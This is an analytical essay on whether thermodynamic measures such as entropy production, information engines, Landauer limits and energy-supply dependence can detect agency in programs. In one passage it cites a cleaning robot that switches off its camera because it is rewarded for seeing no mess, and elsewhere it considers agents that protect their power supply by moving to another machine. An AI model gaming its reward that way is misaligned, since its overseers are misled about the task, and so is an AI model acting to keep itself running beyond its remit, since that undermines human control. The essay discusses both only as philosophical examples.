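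The direction of a process can matter a great deal inside a cell. Wolpert and colleagues describe how cells read the genetic code with about one error in 10,000, which is more accurate than any reversible single-step process could be. Cells do this by using energy for steps that rarely run backwards. Heat from the surroundings drives the molecules, so the measured direction of a process gives a lower limit on the fuel it uses, and that fuel supports something the cell needs. A program's score has no such connection with energy, and a programmer can raise it by adding a counter.

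A program that only counts seconds has an infinite score, while the software forager, which uses information to keep itself running, can score zero if the investigator records only which folders it opens. The food is equally likely to be in either folder, so as long as the forager survives, any sequence of opened folders is as likely as its reverse. If the investigator also records the stages of each hour (reading the memory, opening a folder, waiting), the states follow a one-way cycle and the same forager's score becomes infinite.

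## Deciding whether the restated criteria are still thermodynamic

A program's calculated entropy production can go from zero to infinity while the chip's temperature stays the same, so a quantity can still have a physical name when it no longer measures anything physical. In some devices, however, a better computation does produce more work or less heat, which makes these devices a useful standard of comparison.

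### Engines that run on predictions

A long row of boxes, each holding a single molecule, can serve as a tape in which a molecule in the left half of its box represents 0 and one in the right half represents 1. *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* (Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu, 2020) studies information engines, which are machines that move along a tape, leave every bit random, and use the gain in randomness to lift a weight.

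In a simple version, the engine in effect bets on each bit. A partition separates the two halves of the box. If the engine's model gives a 0 the probability q, the engine slides the partition until the left side fills a fraction q of the box. A molecule on the left then does work of k_B T ln 2q on the partition. For a molecule on the right, the work is k_B T ln 2(1 − q), which is negative when q is above one half, because the engine has to squeeze the molecule into a smaller space. The engine then removes the partition, which leaves the bit random, and moves on. Over a tape of L bits, the total is

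W = k_B T [ln P(tape) + L ln 2]

where P(tape) is the probability that the engine's model gave to that exact tape. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of the model. The engine that lifts the weight highest is therefore the one with the maximum-likelihood model, which is also the model that a standard machine-learning method would select. For a tape with eight 0s and two 1s, four engines without memory would do as follows:

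| Predicted chance of a 0 | Work from ten bits (in units of k_B T) |
|---|---|
| 20% | −6.39 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | +1.93 |
| 99% | −2.36 |

The best engine gains about 8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins. The overconfident engine loses more on the two 1s than it gains on the eight 0s.

Memory can also help an engine extract energy. If a tape alternates between 0 and 1 but could start with either, each bit looks random by itself, and an engine without memory gains nothing. An engine that remembers the previous bit gains nothing from the first bit and k_B T ln 2 from every later one. Boyd and colleagues show that an engine extracts the most work only if its memory holds everything about the earlier bits that helps predict the later ones.

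The result applies only to engines that waste no energy when the tape matches their predictions, which in practice means very slow ones. The engines also don't learn by themselves. Someone else has to run many of them on copies of the same tape and keep the best. Because Boyd and colleagues are willing to call any physical system an agent, their result can be used to rank agents but not to determine which systems are agents.

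The engine that extracts the most work from one tape may do badly on the next. If a short tape reads 000, the best engine for it predicts 0 with certainty. The first 1 on a new tape would require infinite work, because the engine would have to squeeze a molecule into no space at all. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, reduce this problem by penalizing engines for complexity during training. One penalty is the work an engine wastes when its memory starts in a random state and has to synchronize with the tape. The penalties lead to Bayesian updating, which avoids certainty. After three 0s, a Bayesian who started with no preference would give another 0 an 80 per cent chance, and a 1 would require only 0.92 k_B T of work.

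*Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) studies engines that extract work from a series of related quantum systems, one after another. It finds that when the series is fairly predictable, the best strategy extracts less work from the current system to learn more about the later ones, and so extract more work from them. This looks more like agency than a fixed bet does, although the engine starts with a complete mathematical description of the source and only has to infer which state the source is in.

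### Computers built from thermal noise

Digital computers lack this connection by design. *Thermodynamic Computing* (Conte, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers hide the small-scale physics at every level, so that a circuit designer can think about transistors and a programmer about files. This makes computers easier to design, but it also means that engineers work to keep random fluctuations out of the hardware, while programs use energy to generate random numbers.

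In *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier*, Coles, Szczepanski and colleagues (2023) propose using the fluctuations instead. Their machines are built from bits that flip at random and continuous quantities that drift at random. Mathematically, the system behaves like a ball rolling through a hilly landscape with friction and random kicks. A programmer shapes the landscape so that good answers lie in the valleys, and the kicks keep the ball from getting stuck at a poor answer. Another component, called a Maxwell's demon, measures the state and applies a force in response. They expect such machines to suit image generators and other programs that already simulate noise.

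Wiese describes a related idea that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2022. Each device would learn weights suited to its own irregularities, so manufacturers could tolerate differences between devices, and a very large network might run on a few watts. Hinton called this "mortal computation" because what a device has learned dies with it, since its weights would be useless on any other device.

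Normal Computing, the company behind the proposal by Coles and colleagues, announced its first chip in 2025. In 2026 the leading AI models still run on digital chips, and companies copy the same weights onto thousands of those chips.

Physics alone would not make either kind of machine an agent. In a noise-based computer, the programmer still decides where the valleys are, and the same noise could drive a search for winning chess moves or losing ones. A mortal pocket calculator would lose its ability to add when it broke, but it would have no more interest in its survival than an ordinary calculator.

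### The case that only the physical level counts

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, holds that a system is a real agent if and only if its thermodynamics directly implements its cognition. In such a system, the spread of physical states is the uncertainty in its beliefs. Thermodynamic free energy and variational free energy, which Friston and colleagues distinguish, would then be the same quantity in different units.

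The argument starts from a difference between knowledge and desire. A computer can easily store knowledge, because almost any trace can do so if something can decode it, but a desire has to produce movement from within. On Kiefer's account, this movement arises in living things because their structure channels the tendency of energy to spread out. A digital computer has to suppress random motion, because a program fails if its bits flip. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters, in which anything that glows could replace the fire without changing the message.

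Kiefer thinks this explains some faults of AI systems, such as when a cleaning robot switches off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. People also chase rewards in self-defeating ways, for example by taking drugs, but they can gradually change their own drives. A digital agent has no motive to change the rules that determine what its reward means.

The requirement is hard to accept as it stands. An information engine meets it almost perfectly, since the engine's predictions are built into the forces it applies, yet hardly anyone would say that the engine wants to lift the weight. Kiefer, who has described fire as an elementary form of life, might accept the engine as a very simple agent, but the requirement would then exclude very little. Brains also depend less on noise than the argument implies. Wiese points out that random fluctuations in single neurons can average out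 without affecting the behaviour of the whole population.

The third difficulty concerns random numbers. Kiefer accepts a suggestion that replacing a program's pseudo-random generator with a source of physical noise would be a first step towards the right kind of computation. By this standard, the program's motivation would count as slightly more genuine after the replacement, even though it would still make each choice as often as before.

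Jaeger argues that the missing element is self-manufacture. A cell's first goal is to keep making itself, and its other goals, such as approaching food and avoiding poison, follow from that. Jaeger accepts that programs can have purposes and some freedom in choosing tasks, but maintains that the purposes always come from people, even when indirect training makes this easy to overlook.

This is a good explanation of how a bacterium comes to have goals of its own. It is less convincing as proof that nothing can have them any other way, because where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. Breeders selected for the sheepdog's urge to herd, but the urge is still the dog's. Jaeger could answer that the dog, unlike a program, maintains itself and therefore has something at stake. That argument is stronger, but it no longer depends on who supplied the goal.

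### Wiese's four conditions

Wiese asks what might distinguish a conscious organism from a computer that only simulates one, and derives four conditions from the free energy principle.

| Condition | In a conscious organism | In an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The particular body strongly shapes the computation | The same software runs on many machines |
| Energy | The computation uses little energy, because staying alive already includes it | The computation uses far more energy |
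| Causal flow | Inner states interact directly with the states that link them to the outside | Values in memory affect one another only through the processor |
| Existence | The computation helps to keep the organism in existence | The memory exists whatever it contains |

Wiese does not treat all four as requirements for artificial consciousness. Consciousness may have evolved several times in very different bodies, which counts against a strict implementation condition. Energy efficiency gives animals an evolutionary advantage, but that is no reason to think a wasteful system could not be conscious. Both arguments apply equally to agency. If a brain needed twice as much energy to reach the same decisions, its owner would be no less of an agent.

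Wiese finds causal flow the most plausible condition for consciousness. Someone could in principle connect a brain in a vat to a body without rebuilding the brain, but nobody could do the same with the part of an ordinary computer that simulates a brain. The simulated brain and its simulated surroundings share one processor and one memory. Chips that compute inside their memory might meet the condition.

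The argument is weaker for agency. Wiese contrasts a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet, with a game between two virtual chess players, which is a real game of chess. Acting seems closer to the chess case, because when a program orders a bank transfer, the money moves regardless of the route the values took through the computer.

The existence condition carries over best, since it resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's criterion and makes a system's continued existence depend on what it computes. Wiese suspects it may be too strong a requirement for consciousness, and notes that creatures in a virtual world fail it because the computer continues to exist whatever they compute. An AI agent that earned the rent for its server would meet the condition only partly, because the server would pass to another customer if the agent failed.

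### Goals as patterns of response

People who think that organisation matters more than material can start from how we recognise goals in practice. On this view, a system has a goal if it would respond to many different circumstances in ways that bring about the same result. For example, a chess program saves its queen when an opponent attacks it, and would have defended its king if the opponent had attacked that instead, because both moves help it to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related idea, the intentional stance, in which we explain a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it because doing so predicts its behaviour.

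A pattern of responses can stay the same when the hardware changes. Moving the chess program from a data-centre GPU to a laptop might reduce the heat by 90%, but the program would still save its queen, so its goal doesn't depend on the amount of heat.

The definition's weakness is that it admits too much. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 °C after many kinds of disturbance, and a marble in a bowl always settles at the bottom. Behaviour can also mislead, because the best poker player at a table may lose through bad luck. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, use the poker example to argue that an investigator should look at how a system processes information as well as at what it does. Their preprint, which has a co-author at Oxford, offers a criterion that makes no use of heat. It sorts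 systems into three classes:

- In Class I, the output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise. The factor may change over time, but not because of the input.
- In Class II, a fixed rule changes the input in a way that nobody could fully undo from the output, and the output can depend on earlier inputs.
- In Class III, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own output.

In symbols, a Class III system obeys

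Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

where I is the input, R the output, ε the noise, T the rule that turns input into output, and G the way that rule changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class is not enough to make a system one.

They simulated an example of each class: a simple switch modelled on a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it received earlier), and a memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity. When they plotted output against input, the ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which showed memory, while the adaptive one traced a loop that gradually shifted. When they raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, the adaptive device became more sensitive, while the ordinary memristor settled at a constant level.

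The border between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as part of the rule. If the adaptive memristor's sensitivity counts as part of its state, the memristor obeys a fixed set of equations and would belong in Class II. A language model with frozen weights raises the same problem. It follows a fixed rule if the text so far is its state, but earlier text changes how it responds to the next message, so someone could also say its rule adapts. Class III is also broad enough that it presumably includes a radio that lowers its volume after a loud passage.

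### Shared mathematics and the Landauer floor

When a criterion is applied to the program instead of the machine, four possible links to thermodynamics remain: the mathematics, the Landauer limit, the program's dependence on a power supply, and the work its actions cause outside the computer.

The mathematics carries over completely to digital computers, but that isn't enough to make a criterion thermodynamic. Language models, like information engines, learn by assigning higher probability to their training data. When an engine's predictions improve by one nat per symbol, it gains an extra k_B T of work per symbol, or about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins. The same improvement per token in a language model yields no work, because nothing in the GPU converts predictions into work. Similarly, one equation describes both a swinging pendulum and the current in a simple circuit, although they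 are different physical processes.

An investigator can test whether a restated formula still describes energy by asking what converts its result into joules. For the engine, a temperature and a mechanism do this, and the investigator can check the result by measuring how far the weight rises. Nothing comparable converts a program's utility or its chance of survival into joules.

The Landauer floor is a physical limit on any hardware, but it accounts for almost none of a GPU's heat and is the same for useful and useless information. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives an example with three learners. In each of eight rounds, one hidden bit determines which action keeps the learner viable, and a second bit is irrelevant.

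| What the learner stores | Useful information | Minimum heat (bits erased) | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that matters | 1 bit | 16 | 100% |
| Both bits | 1 bit | 24 | 100% |
| The irrelevant bit | 0 bits | 16 | 50% |

The minimum heat is the same for the learner that stores the right bit and the one that stores the wrong bit, so even a perfect heat meter could not distinguish them. The figures assume that each design erases a certain number of bits per round, but that assumption does not depend on which bit matters.

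Djordjevic also cites a result by Still and colleagues that comes closer to distinguishing useful information. A driven system must waste at least k_B T of work for every nat of stored information that does not help predict what comes next. This bound applies to memories with no predictive value, but not to accurate predictions of things that make no difference to the system. Djordjevic therefore adds a filter for usefulness, and accepts that what counts as survival or success is a choice that physics alone does not settle.

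### A power supply that the program can protect

Every running program depends on a supply of energy, and some programs can affect how long that supply lasts. This link is much more promising because it connects energy with persistence, as in a cell.

Suppose a program runs a weather station with a solar panel and a battery that holds 100 watt-hours at dusk. The station draws 8 watts in normal use and 2 watts in a slow mode. The panel starts charging the battery again after 10 hours on clear nights and after 18 hours on foggy ones. Normal use would need 80 watt-hours on a clear night and 144 on a foggy one, so on foggy nights the station would shut down before charging resumed. The program reads a fog forecast and, if fog is likely, switches to the slow mode, which needs only 36 watt-hours for the 18 hours.

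If half the nights are foggy and the forecast is always right, the station always lasts until morning. An investigator can scramble the forecasts, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, so that they are unrelated to the weather. The station then fails on foggy nights when the forecast is "clear", which is a quarter of all nights. The forecast provides one bit of semantic information and raises the chance of survival from 0.75 to 1.

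This calculation resembles the one for the software forager, but the battery adds real physics. Its charge is in joules, and a programmer cannot increase it by editing a number. The result therefore depends on the hardware:

| Station | Survival with correct forecasts | Survival with scrambled forecasts | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| New chip that draws 4 watts in normal use | 1 | 1 | 0 |
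| Original chip with a 5-watt dummy load | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

With the efficient chip, the station needs at most 72 watt-hours, so it lasts through every night whatever the forecast. With the dummy load, it survives only when a wrong forecast makes it run slowly on a clear night. The same program with the same forecasts can therefore have information that is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

A thermodynamic criterion ought to classify the program, the chip and the battery together, because the value of information depends on what the whole system needs. A bacterium's information about sugar, for example, would lose its value if the bacterium needed hardly any sugar. This is awkward for someone who wants to classify the program alone.

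The dependence is still weak evidence of agency. A weather station is only a little more sophisticated than a thermostat, and a program can also depend on things other than energy, such as a licence that expires at midnight. The dependence is more interesting if a system can protect its energy supply in many ways, such as saving power, asking for a new battery and moving to another machine, and chooses whichever works. Even then, protecting the supply may not be its main goal, since almost any lengthy task requires a computer that stays on.

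### Work outside the computer

The fourth link is the energy that a program's actions release or redirect in the world. Suppose a program controls the heating in an office when it is 0 °C outside, and keeping the office at 20 °C takes 12 kilowatts. If somebody changes the target to 15 °C, the heating needs about 9 kilowatts, but the chip running the program still draws 5 watts. The change of goal can therefore be detected from the office's gas use but not from the chip's heat.

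The gas meter reading is not enough to identify the goal, because an open window would also change it. The investigator can open a window deliberately and see whether the boiler works harder until the office is back at 20 °C. This is the counterfactual test again, with energy use as one of the observations. It works less well for a chess program, because the program's moves cause about the same amount of work outside the computer whether they win or lose.

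Fagan's measure of intelligence also counts work outside the computer, but someone has to supply the goal. Takahashi and Hayashi avoid naming a goal by using empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. If four commands reliably lead to four different results, the agent has two bits of empowerment. They divide empowerment by the energy used. The number of bits depends on the program and its connections to the world, while the energy depends on the hardware, so an inefficient chip would lower the score without reducing the agent's influence. Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, so an agent that heats the office and one that cools it can have the same score.

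### Four checks for a proposed criterion

An investigator can find out what a criterion responds to by making one change at a time and applying the criterion again:

- New hardware: run the same program on a chip that uses half the energy. If the verdict changes, the criterion concerns the machine, or the machine and the program together.
- Dummy load: add a process that only burns power, as Meta does to smooth its demand. A criterion that then gives a higher score is rewarding waste.
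- Re-encoding: store the same data in another form, for instance encrypted. Encrypted data look random, so the chip may flip more bits and run hotter, but the program's choices stay the same.
- Changed goal: reverse what the program pursues, and in a separate test make it choose at random. A criterion that claims to reveal goals should distinguish a player that tries to win from one that tries to lose. A criterion that only claims to detect agents should treat those two alike and give a different verdict on the random player.

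The main candidates would probably respond as follows when the goal is reversed and nothing else changes:

| Measure | New hardware | Dummy load | Re-encoding | Reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the chip | Changes | Changes | Can change | No reliable change |
| Landauer floor for the task | Same | Same | Same | Same, unless the inputs change |
| Work gained by an information engine | Changes if the engine wastes more | Net work falls | Same | Changes, because an engine that bets the wrong way loses work |
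| Entropy production from the program's states | Same | Same | Same if each state keeps its own label | Changes only if steps reverse more or less often |
| Value of information about the power supply | Can change | Can change | Same | Same if the new goal needs the same power |
| Work caused outside the computer | Same | Same | Same | Often changes |
| Class assigned by Kagan and colleagues | Same | Same | Can change | Same |

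If a program must get the same verdict on any hardware, the criterion can't depend on how much energy the hardware uses. To count the energy used inside the computer, we therefore have to test the program together with a particular machine and power supply. We can still judge the program alone using the work it causes outside the computer, but we have to intervene to find out which results it would keep bringing about.
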